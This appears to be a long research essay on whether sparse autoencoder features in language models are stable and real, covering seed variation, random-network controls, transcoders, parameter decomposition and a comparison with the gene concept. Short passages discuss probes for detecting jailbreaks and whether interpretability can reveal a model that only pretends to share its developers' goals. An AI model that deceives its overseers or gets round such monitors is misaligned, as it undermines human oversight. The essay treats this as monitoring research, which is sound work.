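Gerasimov and colleagues tested a version of this idea with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 features, 80 had their own directions and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds found the first 80 almost every time, but their latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs recovered the plane more consistently than expected by chance. By the circle calculation, latents spread evenly around the plane would always have matched, so the SAEs' latents were evidently not spread that evenly.

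Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions the directions of stable and unstable latents effectively fill in GPT-2, comparing sets of the same size. Unstable latents filled about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and stable ones filled about 620. The main directions of the unstable set in one run also described the unstable sets of other runs well.

Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because a randomly chosen subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of any vector's squared length. In a more convincing test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents in one run from their decoder directions alone, and it worked almost as well on other runs. Unstable latents therefore tend to appear in the same region of the space each time, even though their individual directions change. The researchers acknowledge that this does not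 prove that every unstable latent results from a free choice within a shared subspace.

### Attempts to make SAEs agree

One remedy is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of independently trained SAEs, removed near duplicates and used the 16,384 that recurred most often as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Its automatic explanations scored slightly higher, averaging 0.85 instead of 0.82. But the further training moved some latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. The method also requires training several SAEs to obtain one, and deals with ambiguous subspaces mainly by leaving out the latents that differ between runs.

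Another approach restricts the directions latents can take. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Thomas Fel and colleagues require each direction to be a weighted average of reference points, typically the centres of clusters in the activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. They tested this on vision models and reported much more stable dictionaries.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute this stability to initialization. All the archetypal runs began from the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training, while the ordinary SAEs began from different random weights. They therefore distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, where runs that start with different dictionaries converge.

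To test whether the archetypal restriction stabilizes latents, they also trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia 160M from random starts. They measured the average distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from each latent to the nearest one in the other run. After 50 million tokens, it was about 0.35 for the archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. With the shared start, the distance stayed at zero throughout. In this setting, the restriction itself slowed convergence between runs.

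Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the measure. Activations often share a large average component, which makes all the reference points look alike. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if we subtract their average, (10, 0), the resulting vectors point in opposite directions. In Pythia, the average cosine similarity between cluster centres was 0.36 before such a correction and almost exactly zero after it.

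A shared seed can also mislead researchers who compare SAEs from different layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this partly explains why other researchers could match latents so well between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

Song and colleagues hope to get agreement by choosing a suitable design and dictionary size. They rely on a theorem about sparse codes, which are lists of strengths with at most *k* nonzero entries. Under the theorem, two dictionaries must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their directions, if three conditions hold: both rebuild the data perfectly from such codes, neither gives the same output for two different codes, and the data contain enough different combinations of active entries. The circle violates the second condition, since in a plane any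 latent is a combination of two others. Song and colleagues also note that nobody can verify the third condition for real activations.

In their tests on artificial data, the results depended on the dictionary size. With 16 latents for 16 true features, the latents of TopK SAEs had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true features, against 0.63 for penalty-trained SAEs. SAEs with 160 latents for 80 features also recovered the features well, with an average of 0.95, but agreed with one another less, at 0.77. The spare latents allowed several acceptable ways to represent the same feature, and different runs ended up with different ones. With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery was low, at 0.75, and so was agreement between runs, at 0.60. An analyst can't match the dictionary to the number of features in a language model, because nobody knows that number.

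### Predicting which latents will recur

Training many SAEs to find out which latents recur takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability within a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M from three seeds, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. They found that 64% of latents were stable when 64 were active per input, 56% when 128 were active, and 3% when 256 were active. With 256, most latents never became active, and only about 16% of those that did were stable.

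The best single predictor of a latent's stability was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was more crowded 82% of the time. Using how often each latent was active identified the stable one only 61% of the time, and combining six measures raised this to 87%.

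Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave more freedom. Chance could explain the result, since packing more latents into a plane, as in the circle, brings neighbours closer together and makes chance matches more likely. But a chance match would not necessarily be active on the same text. In the SAEs with 64 or 128 active latents, the typical correlation between a stable latent's activity and its match's was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest latent in the other run. The matches therefore seem to be real counterparts.

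All three runs used the same data order, as did the runs by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues. Lim and colleagues point out that sharing an order probably makes latents easier to match, so agreement may be lower when the order changes as well.

### Whether the effects carry over

Two latents with similar directions may still affect the network differently, because they may be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compared the effects of matching latents in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that process images. Li removed a latent's contribution at one layer, recorded the change in the network's final output, and then did the same with the matching latent from another run. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 0.25 of the squared size of the first. A match that produced the same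 change at half the size would just pass.

Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% passed, compared with 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% in layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions. The first setting also had by far the most active latents, an average of 552 against 76 in the last. Because the layer and dictionary size also differed between those two settings, we can't tell which of the three factors caused the difference in pass rates.

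Every pair of latents that passed had similar directions, with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but in layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs above that threshold still failed. A latent that counts as shared by the usual rule may therefore have a noticeably different effect in another run. These results come from image networks, and language models may differ.

Li also tried replacing a latent with a weighted sum of the contributions of all the latents in the other SAE. Among pairs with lower cosines, this rarely helped, and at most 11 passed in any setting. The circle shows that such a replacement can fail even when the second SAE has the information. At 60 degrees, removing the first run's latent at 0 degrees leaves its latent at 120 degrees in place. The second run has only one active latent there, and removing it leaves nothing. No weighting of the second run's latents can reproduce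 the effect of the first removal at every point. If each run uses the fewest latents it can, the best weighting over the whole circle has an error of about 0.64 at that layer, well above Li's limit.

Removing all three latents would have the same effect in each run, because together they reconstruct the same points. A better test of basis ambiguity would therefore be to remove whole groups of latents that span a recurring subspace. If two runs differ only in how they divide the subspace, the effects should agree even where no individual latents match.

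## Whether features are found or made by the method

A sceptic could argue that SAEs make their units rather than find them, though each step of the argument is open to question. The argument assumes that an adequate method would recover a natural unit every time researchers applied it to the same model. If SAEs are adequate but their latents change with the dictionary size and the seed, the latents are not natural units of the model.

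Only some latents vary. Gerasimov and colleagues found a stable core of latents in GPT-2 Small that mattered more for reconstruction than the unstable ones, and the argument from variation doesn't apply to this core.

The adequacy of SAEs is more doubtful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 features with random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. Each SAE was set up to match, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered three, although it explained about two-thirds of the variation in the activations.

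In a more realistic version, some features were active in about six of every 100 activations and others in about three of every million. Every design now explained about 71% of the variation, but the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the features and the other three designs 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Because the features had been built into the data, the low recovery was a failure of the SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs performed poorly here, although they had matched the true features best in *SynthSAEBench*, where most features belonged to hierarchies. Which design is adequate seems to depend on how the true features are arranged, and nobody knows how they are arranged in a language model.

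Even a perfect tool might give different results if a model has several real groupings that cross one another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* criticises the assumption of a "One True Decomposition" on these grounds. Researchers see the splitting of latents as a problem because they expect one level of detail to be correct, but biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. The paper recommends judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

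This defence works better for dictionary size than for seeds, since an analyst's purpose can favour coarse or fine categories but not one seed over another. Two seeds could still lead to different groupings that are equally faithful to the model, as with the latents spread around a circle, so instability alone can't show that a latent is an artifact. But stability across runs is one reason to think a latent is not an artifact, so a latent that appears in only one of many runs needs other support.

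### Recurrence and causal effect

Realists about features can point to the latents that recur. If SAEs trained from different random weights keep arriving at the same direction, the simplest explanation is that something in the model's activations leads them there. Realists can add that adjusting some latents has the expected effect. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the best known case, in which Anthropic adjusted a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge and the resulting chatbot mentioned the bridge in every response.

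Runs of one method share its biases, which weakens the argument from recurrence. They all use the same loss, favor sparse descriptions and treat features as additive. For example, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, so a latent for "starts with S, except in 'short'" could turn up in run after run because the sparsity penalty favors it.

A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues partly answers this objection. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found few stable latents, so the shared method does not produce recurrence by itself. The method could still produce recurrence in combination with the structure of a trained network, as it does in absorption. Agreement between methods with different assumptions would be better evidence than agreement between seeds.

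### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Many researchers also take it as a good sign when a latent has a clear explanation. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how reliable this sign is by training SAEs on language models with random weights. These models have learned nothing, so any plausible explanations of their latents must come from something other than learning by the model.

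They compared five versions of each Pythia model they used, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first was the ordinary trained model, and the second was the same model before training. In the third and fourth, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, but the fourth kept the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into a vector. The fifth, a control, had the trained weights but received fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input every time.

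For each version they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and a dictionary 64 times as large as the number of dimensions, then drew 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from texts that activated it. The model then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

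In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Training the SAEs on more data did not change the pattern in the models where Heap and colleagues tried it.

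In one random network, a latent responded to the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". Other latents responded to "papers" or "tasks". These examples suggest that some latents in random networks are easy to describe because they respond to a single token, which even a random network turns into similar activations each time.

Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In the random models it generally stayed lower. Some latents in the trained models were active on many tokens and still had good explanations, whereas in the random models explanations tended to get worse as the number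 of tokens grew.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, but they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They cite a study of chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, though board games may lack the sparse structure that language has. Their own experiments used only one family of models and one model as the judge.

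The latents of a random network need not be inventions of the SAE either. Suppose an input *x* is a sum of sparse features with strengths *z* and directions *D*, and the network multiplies it by a random matrix *W*:

$$x = Dz, \qquad Wx = (WD)z$$

The output is a sum of the same sparse features in new directions. An SAE that finds these features has found something real, but they come from the text rather than from anything the network learned. Asking whether a unit is "found or made" leaves out this third possibility.

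### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues reversed the test by using trained language models and randomizing parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the dictionary directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In a milder version, each direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third version, they fixed the encoder directions at random values. These directions largely determine which inputs activate each latent.

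The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 73,728 latents. Causal editing transfers latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves other facts unchanged, such as the language spoken there. The score averages success on both counts.

| Version of the SAE | Share of variation explained (JumpReLU SAEs) | Causal editing score (BatchTopK SAEs) |
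|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and the editing scores come from several levels of sparsity. The mildly restricted BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 for its automatic explanations, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. In another test, the researchers classified texts using only the latent that best separated examples with and without some concept. At one level of sparsity, the SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

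These results undermine the tests, but "random" understates how much the mildly restricted SAE could learn. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can point this component in any perpendicular direction, so a latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that was orthogonal to it at first. The SAEs with fully fixed parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs.

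A latent's causal effect on the model's behaviour also does not establish that the latent is the model's unit for the concept in its label. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject area they controlled. Most latents tracked at most one of these concepts, but each concept was spread over many latents, and a classifier's performance levelled off only once it used at least ten. Changing a latent's strength usually affected several concepts, even if the concepts had been uncorrelated in the SAE's training data.

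The realist case is strongest for a latent that recurs across seeds, has no counterpart in a random network, and changes one thing without disturbing others. Few published latents have passed all three tests.

### A dictionary as a useful cut

Pragmatists treat a dictionary as one way to divide up a model's activations, and think analysts should choose and judge it by how well it serves their task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind moved towards this position. They doubted that a canonical set of "true concepts" exists, and argued that an imperfect description could still help researchers debug a model or find out whether it is only pretending to share its developers' goals. But they reasoned that if SAEs are to help with such ambitious aims later, SAEs should already beat simpler methods at something.

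The researchers tested the detection of harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They expected a classifier that uses a few SAE latents to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better than a linear probe, because the probe can use the whole activation and might pick up accidental patterns. Instead, the linear probe did better, scoring above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect. A classifier using a single latent could not fit the training data well. One using about 20 latents could, but it did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

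Part of the reason was that the SAE lost information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activation. Another possibility is that the model has no simple unit for harmful intent, in which case a perfect SAE would not have one either. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team made SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool.

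Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison with 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on each task, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to new data. They tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the options would improve this practitioner's results. Under normal conditions, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE classifier for 14 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without SAEs.

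They also tried conditions in which they expected interpretable latents to help, namely few examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, but SAEs gave no average improvement in any of them. On eight tasks where the new data differed systematically from the training data, for instance in language, SAE classifiers often did worse than ordinary ones. Simple methods without SAEs could also achieve similar results in finding faults in datasets, a task for which SAEs had first seemed useful.

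Peng and colleagues think that in each of these failures, the researchers already knew the concept they wanted to detect or act on. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the activation it came from, so direct methods unsurprisingly do better. They argue that SAEs are better suited to listing concepts that nobody has specified. Their two examples are a study that used SAEs to find properties of news headlines that predict how many readers engage with them, and Anthropic's work on the intermediate steps by which a model adds numbers or plans a line of poetry.

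The distinction fits the results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them, and it rests on only two main successes. The DeepMind team's work gives it some support. One of their most informative latents responded to question marks, which led them to discover, without looking for it, that only the harmless prompts in their data included questions. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could make the same kind of discovery without an SAE. A latent that reveals a flaw in a dataset, or predicts which headlines people click on, is also better evidence about the texts than about the model.

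A dictionary's usefulness does not always show whether its features are real. A linear probe learns from labelled examples and an SAE does not, so an SAE could describe the model correctly and still perform worse than the probe. An SAE with random directions could also be good enough for some tasks. A pragmatist can accept this, but needs a reliable way to tell which dictionary is more useful.

Chanin's 2026 audit of SAEBench is therefore a problem for pragmatists too, because it showed that two of the benchmark's tests are unfit for comparing SAEs. The audit checked how much scores change when a test is repeated on the same SAE, whether they match the truth on artificial data, and whether they differ between SAEs at different stages of training. The remaining tests were noisier and worse at distinguishing SAEs than researchers had assumed. The most reliable test, a version of classification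 with a few latents, still had trouble separating variants of the same design. Korznikov and colleagues' SAE with random directions could match a trained one on this type of task, so a test can be repeatable without showing that an SAE has recovered features.

### Safety claims that need a complete list

The pragmatic position is more limiting in safety work than in debugging. An analyst can use an incomplete dictionary to show that a latent predicts deception in certain situations, and can check this on new examples. It is harder to support the claim that a model has no feature for deception, because the dictionary may have missed it. Larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones lack, and a latent can fail to activate when its concept is present.

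Training more SAEs only partly helps. If a dangerous feature has its own latent in half of all runs, and the runs are independent, five runs will all miss it about 3% of the time. If the sparsity penalty always causes the feature to be merged into other latents, a thousand runs will miss it too. The analyst can't tell from the dictionaries which case applies.

Developers can instead monitor a model with probes for particular harms, and the DeepMind results suggest that this can work well with little compute. But someone has to think of the harm and collect examples before training a probe. Without a complete list of the model's features, developers lack assurance about dangers nobody has anticipated, which was one of the main attractions of cataloguing them.

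### Transcoders

Some researchers have responded by changing what the method decomposes. An SAE's latents describe what is present at one point in the network. A transcoder instead takes the input of a part of the network, usually a feedforward layer, and predicts that part's output. If *x* is the input and *F*(*x*) the layer's output, a typical transcoder minimises

$$\lVert F(x)-T(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

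where *f*(*x*) is the list of latent strengths and *T*(*x*) is the output that the transcoder builds from them. It is a sparse substitute for the layer, so researchers can trace how latents in one layer contribute to latents in the next. Anthropic's work on addition and poetry used a version of this method that spans several layers.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues that transcoders are more interpretable than sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Given Heap and colleagues' results, greater interpretability alone does not show that transcoder latents are units of the model. The figures from SAEs trained with different random seeds cannot settle the question for transcoders either. Korznikov and colleagues did not include transcoders in their experiments with random parts, although they say the same test would apply.

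Transcoders may well show some of the same instability, because the analyst still chooses the dictionary size, sparsity and seed, and the penalty still favours combined latents. Having to imitate a layer's computation rules out some dictionaries that only rebuild activations. But two transcoders could imitate the same layer equally well with different latents, for instance if the layer's outputs are spread evenly around a circle. Smith and colleagues did not expect transcoders to change the overall picture soon.

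### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition starts from the network's weights instead of its activations. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and their colleagues introduced one such method in January 2025. It splits the weights into components that must add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few as possible for any one input. The components are parts of the network's mechanism, such as the weights that carry out one step of a calculation.

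The researchers tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they knew, and it recovered them. But it needed a lot of computation, and its results were sensitive to the analyst's settings. In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey proposed a version that was less sensitive to settings and worked on slightly larger networks. It splits each weight matrix into very simple pieces and learns to predict which ones the network needs for a given input. During training it randomly weakens the others, and the network's output should stay the same. Recovering known mechanisms in small networks is good evidence that the method is accurate there, but it doesn't show whether two runs on a large language model would give the same result.

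Requiring the components to add up to the original weights prevents the method from describing a different network, but it does not make the answer unique. Consider a layer that passes on two numbers unchanged. Its weight matrix is the sum of one component that passes on the first number and another that passes on the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

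The last two matrices are an equally exact and simple split, along axes rotated by 45 degrees. If only one of the two numbers is ever active at a time, the method should select the unrotated split, because that split needs one component per input instead of two. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, nearly every input needs both components at any angle, and nothing in the weights or the data favours one split over another.

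## Where the comparison between gene and feature holds and where it fails

Several writers have compared parts of neural networks with biological units, including genes. Chris Olah tries three comparisons in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), which he calls a rough note. In the first, neurons are like genes, because a polysemantic neuron resembles a gene with several unrelated effects (pleiotropy). In the second, features are like genes because they compete during training. Several neurons may at first detect similar things, but once one does it best, the others turn to something else, much as one version of a gene can displace the others in a population. In the third, the weights are like DNA. The second and third don't fit together well, since a gene is a piece of DNA but a feature is something the weights compute.

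Bereska and Gavves, following a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues, compare features to cells. But a direction in activation space has no boundary like a cell's membrane, which can be seen under a microscope. A 2022 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread likens the weights to a compiled program and a feature direction to one of its variables. However, nobody chose a language model's features the way programmers choose a program's variables.

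Votsis (2025), in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, compares how scientists revise concepts with how engineers revise features. For example, physicists split the concept of mass into rest mass and relativistic mass. He doesn't discuss the gene, and the features he discusses are mostly dataset variables, which engineers select or combine to make training easier.

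No detailed published comparison of the gene with the feature seems to exist, so other researchers have not yet had the chance to criticise the argument that follows.

### Tests that stopped agreeing

The comparison holds best for how the two concepts fragmented. Classical geneticists expected inheritance, mutation, recombination and function to identify the same unit, and Benzer's phage experiments showed that they do not. Interpretability researchers also expect one unit to meet several requirements. Barez and colleagues require it to match a human concept and influence related behaviour, and others expect it to have a single direction, to be indivisible, or to match one SAE latent. A model's representation of the days of the week meets only some of these requirements. The model's answers depend on the day's position on a circle, but the circle takes up two dimensions and many latents.

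In both fields, researchers have applied two tests to the same items and obtained conflicting results. Benzer's mutants r164 and r168 recombined normally but failed to complement each other. In Li's study of image networks, many pairs of latents had similar directions but clearly different effects.

Benzer's conflict arose simply because one functional unit contains many places where a mutation can occur. Li's conflict may result partly from his cutoffs. Suppose two removals change a layer by equal amounts in directions with a cosine of 0.7, the minimum that counted as similar. The squared difference between the changes is then 2 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6 times the squared size of either change. Li allowed at most 0.25, which would require a cosine of at least 0.875. This calculation is only a rough guide, because he measured the change in the network's final output rather than in the layer, but it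 suggests that a stricter definition of "similar" would remove some of the disagreement.

For decades, the different criteria for a gene identified the same units, at least at the resolution geneticists could achieve, whereas the criteria for a feature in language models have never agreed in this way. The nearest equivalent is early work on vision networks, where some neurons had a recognisable meaning and also affected the network's behaviour as expected.

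Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, consider neuroscience the relevant precedent. Neuroscientists first tried to explain how the brain recognises objects by finding single cells that respond to, say, a face. They later studied the information that many cells carry together, and then how the cells' joint activity changes over time. Hu and colleagues argue that research on vision networks has followed a very similar path.

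Neuroscience is closer than genetics to interpretability in subject matter, because brains and artificial networks can both spread information over many neurons. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, researchers could still read off information about a task after excluding every neuron selective for it. The gene is still a useful comparison because several concepts of it have stayed in use side by side, which shows how a field can work with more than one unit for a long time.

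The comparison also holds in that different tasks favour different units. Breeding doesn't require a gene's exact boundaries, whereas a database entry does. In Leask and colleagues' classification tests, the best dictionary size also depended on the task. Hu and colleagues add, however, that researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis and check it against neighbouring levels. If one neuron seems to explain a behaviour, for example, they can test whether the rest of the population carries the same information. In genetics, it took experiments to show that the whole *CDKN2A* locus was the wrong unit for explaining tumours.

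### Splicing and splitting

Splicing and the splitting of latents are different kinds of event, despite their similar names. A cell splices RNA whether or not anyone is studying it, and two groups independently found evidence of splicing. Latents split when an analyst trains an SAE with a larger dictionary, while the language model stays the same.

Feature splitting is better compared to an increase in the resolution of a genetic map. As Benzer collected more mutants, his map of the rII region gained new sites and kept the old ones. A larger dictionary can also reveal finer distinctions, such as different kinds of base64 text. The comparison fails because a larger dictionary can also change what an existing kind of latent responds to, as when a latent for words that start with S stops responding to "short".

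Olah's note uses "split" in another sense, for a difference between the networks themselves. Every vision network he had studied contained high-low frequency detectors, which respond to a boundary between fine and coarse patterns. In some of the largest networks, he found separate detectors for narrower ranges, such as medium and low frequencies. Olah considered comparing this to genome duplication, after which the two copies of a gene can evolve separately, but nothing in a network's training corresponds to the copying. He also considered an evolutionary tree and a large ecosystem with many niches, but found no analogy that quite fitted.

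A real counterpart to splicing would be a process in which the model itself builds different units from the same parts. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a possible case. It reports that, at least in many cases, some of the units that influence a model's behaviour are products of two vectors, a filler and a role. In the sentence "Anna called Ben", for example, the filler "Anna" would have the role of subject. The usual way to combine a filler *f* with a role *r* is to multiply every number in one by every number in the other, which gives their tensor product, *f* ⊗ *r*. The dot product of two such combinations is

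$$(f_1\otimes r_1)\cdot(f_2\otimes r_2)=(f_1\cdot f_2)(r_1\cdot r_2)$$

If the directions for "subject" and "object" are perpendicular, the last factor is zero, so "Anna as subject" and "Anna as object" are perpendicular too, although both contain Anna. An analyst who compared latents by cosine similarity would see no connection between them. With 100 names and five roles, a model could build 500 combinations from 105 parts. An SAE with one latent for each combination would be like a list of the 38,016 possible *Dscam1* messenger RNAs that didn't show the exons they are made from.

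Researchers can test whether a model builds its units from separate roles and fillers by changing the filler and leaving the role alone, for example by replacing the subject of a sentence with Ben. If the model then processes Ben as the subject in every respect, the parts are as real as exons. If the intervention works only for combinations that were common in training, the model may have learned each combination separately.

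### Shared letters and overlapping directions

"Overlap" also means different things in the two fields. In the phage ΦX174, a letter of DNA either belongs to both gene D and gene E or it doesn't, so biologists can count the shared letters. Two features in superposition have directions less than 90 degrees apart, and their interference depends on the angle rather than on a number of shared parts. Neighbours in Elhage and colleagues' pentagon are 72 degrees apart and interfere at a strength of about 0.31. At 85 degrees the figure would be about 0.09, and an analyst would have to decide whether that still counts as overlap.

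A mutation in a DNA letter shared by two genes can damage both proteins even if the cell makes them at different times, whereas features interfere with each other only while at least one of them is active.

Barrell and his colleagues directly read the DNA letters that genes D and E share, but the evidence for overlapping features in language models is less direct. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that research on superposition assumes the features it studies are linear directions, then examines whether they can still be recovered when those directions overlap.

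The survey also gives a reason to doubt Olah's comparison of polysemantic neurons with pleiotropic genes. A network can represent two features in perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features at about 0.71 of full strength, even though the features still don't interfere. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from such rotations rather than from superposition. Pleiotropy has other causes. *SHH*, for example, affects both the limbs and the brain because an embryo uses the gene's protein in both.

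### What stays fixed

Every molecular concept of the gene picks out bases in a sequence that anyone can look up, whether or not the concept includes introns, enhancers or scattered segments. Two biologists who disagree about where *SHH* ends can therefore state their disagreement as two sets of positions on the same chromosome.

A network's weights are the obvious counterpart to the DNA sequence. They are fixed after training, and anyone with the file can see their exact values. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it a paradox that researchers know networks completely at this level and still don't understand them. Gilbert's comparison of biologists with a child who can spell but hardly read describes a similar situation, so the paradox does not rule out using weights as a shared reference.

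A feature does not occupy a particular stretch of weights the way a gene occupies positions in the DNA. A direction in the residual stream depends on many weights in earlier layers, and each of those weights can contribute to many features. One could also rotate the residual stream, changing a very large number of weights, without changing the model's behaviour. DNA permits something similar on a small scale, since several codons can stand for the same amino acid, but swapping one for another leaves the rest of the sequence in place.

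These problems are manageable for a single published model. Everyone can use the same file, so one researcher can specify a direction by the model, the layer and the vector, and another can test exactly that direction. Researchers can then say precisely what they disagree about, which is partly what a DNA sequence lets them do for genes. Neither the model file nor the DNA sequence shows by itself where the features or genes are. DNA does have an advantage, because cells read its coding sequences in codons. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a network's built-in parts, such as neurons, attention heads and layers, do not divide its representations naturally.

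Comparisons between models are harder. Geneticists can align a gene in two people letter by letter because both inherited it from common ancestors. Two separately trained networks have no common ancestor, so a given weight in one has no counterpart in the other. Olah compares the recurrence of features across networks to convergent evolution, such as dolphins and bats evolving echolocation independently. This comparison fits better than shared genes, but it offers less hope of a fixed reference, because convergence can produce the same ability by different means. Olah notes that features are internal to a network, so their recurrence may be more like different lineages arriving at the same chemical.

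The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a stronger claim about recurrence. It holds that as models grow, they increasingly agree on which inputs are similar, because they all approximate the same reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that this agreement doesn't settle what a model's internal states represent. Suppose a state is active for dogs and for horses in poor light. It could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent anything with a doglike outline. Two networks could share the state in either case.

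Landau and Keren also cite work by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that accidental correlations become more common as models grow. When they controlled for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, although some local ones remained. Tests of whether features recur across models therefore need to control for chance, as do tests of whether they recur across SAE seeds.

Within one model, subspaces that recur across seeds might serve as a reference. Hu and colleagues cite them as an example of stability above the level of individual units. They also cite studies in which circuits carried out much the same algorithm at different stages of training and in models of different sizes, although the components implementing it changed.

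A recurring subspace is more useful when it is small. The plane that contains the days of the week is specific enough to study, but the unstable latents of GPT-2 Small span more than half of the model's dimensions, so knowing that a latent lies in that subspace hardly narrows down its location. A small recurring subspace would be comparable to a locus. Biologists agree on where *CDKN2A* is, even if some count one gene there and others two, and researchers could similarly agree on a plane while dividing it into different latents.

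### Gene databases and public dictionaries

Shared databases also help biologists work together despite their different concepts of the gene. The closest equivalent for features is Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the latents of published SAEs. *ConceptTracer* (2026) presents a tool for studying individual neurons, and its developers say Neuronpedia is the only other application they know of for exploring neural representations interactively.

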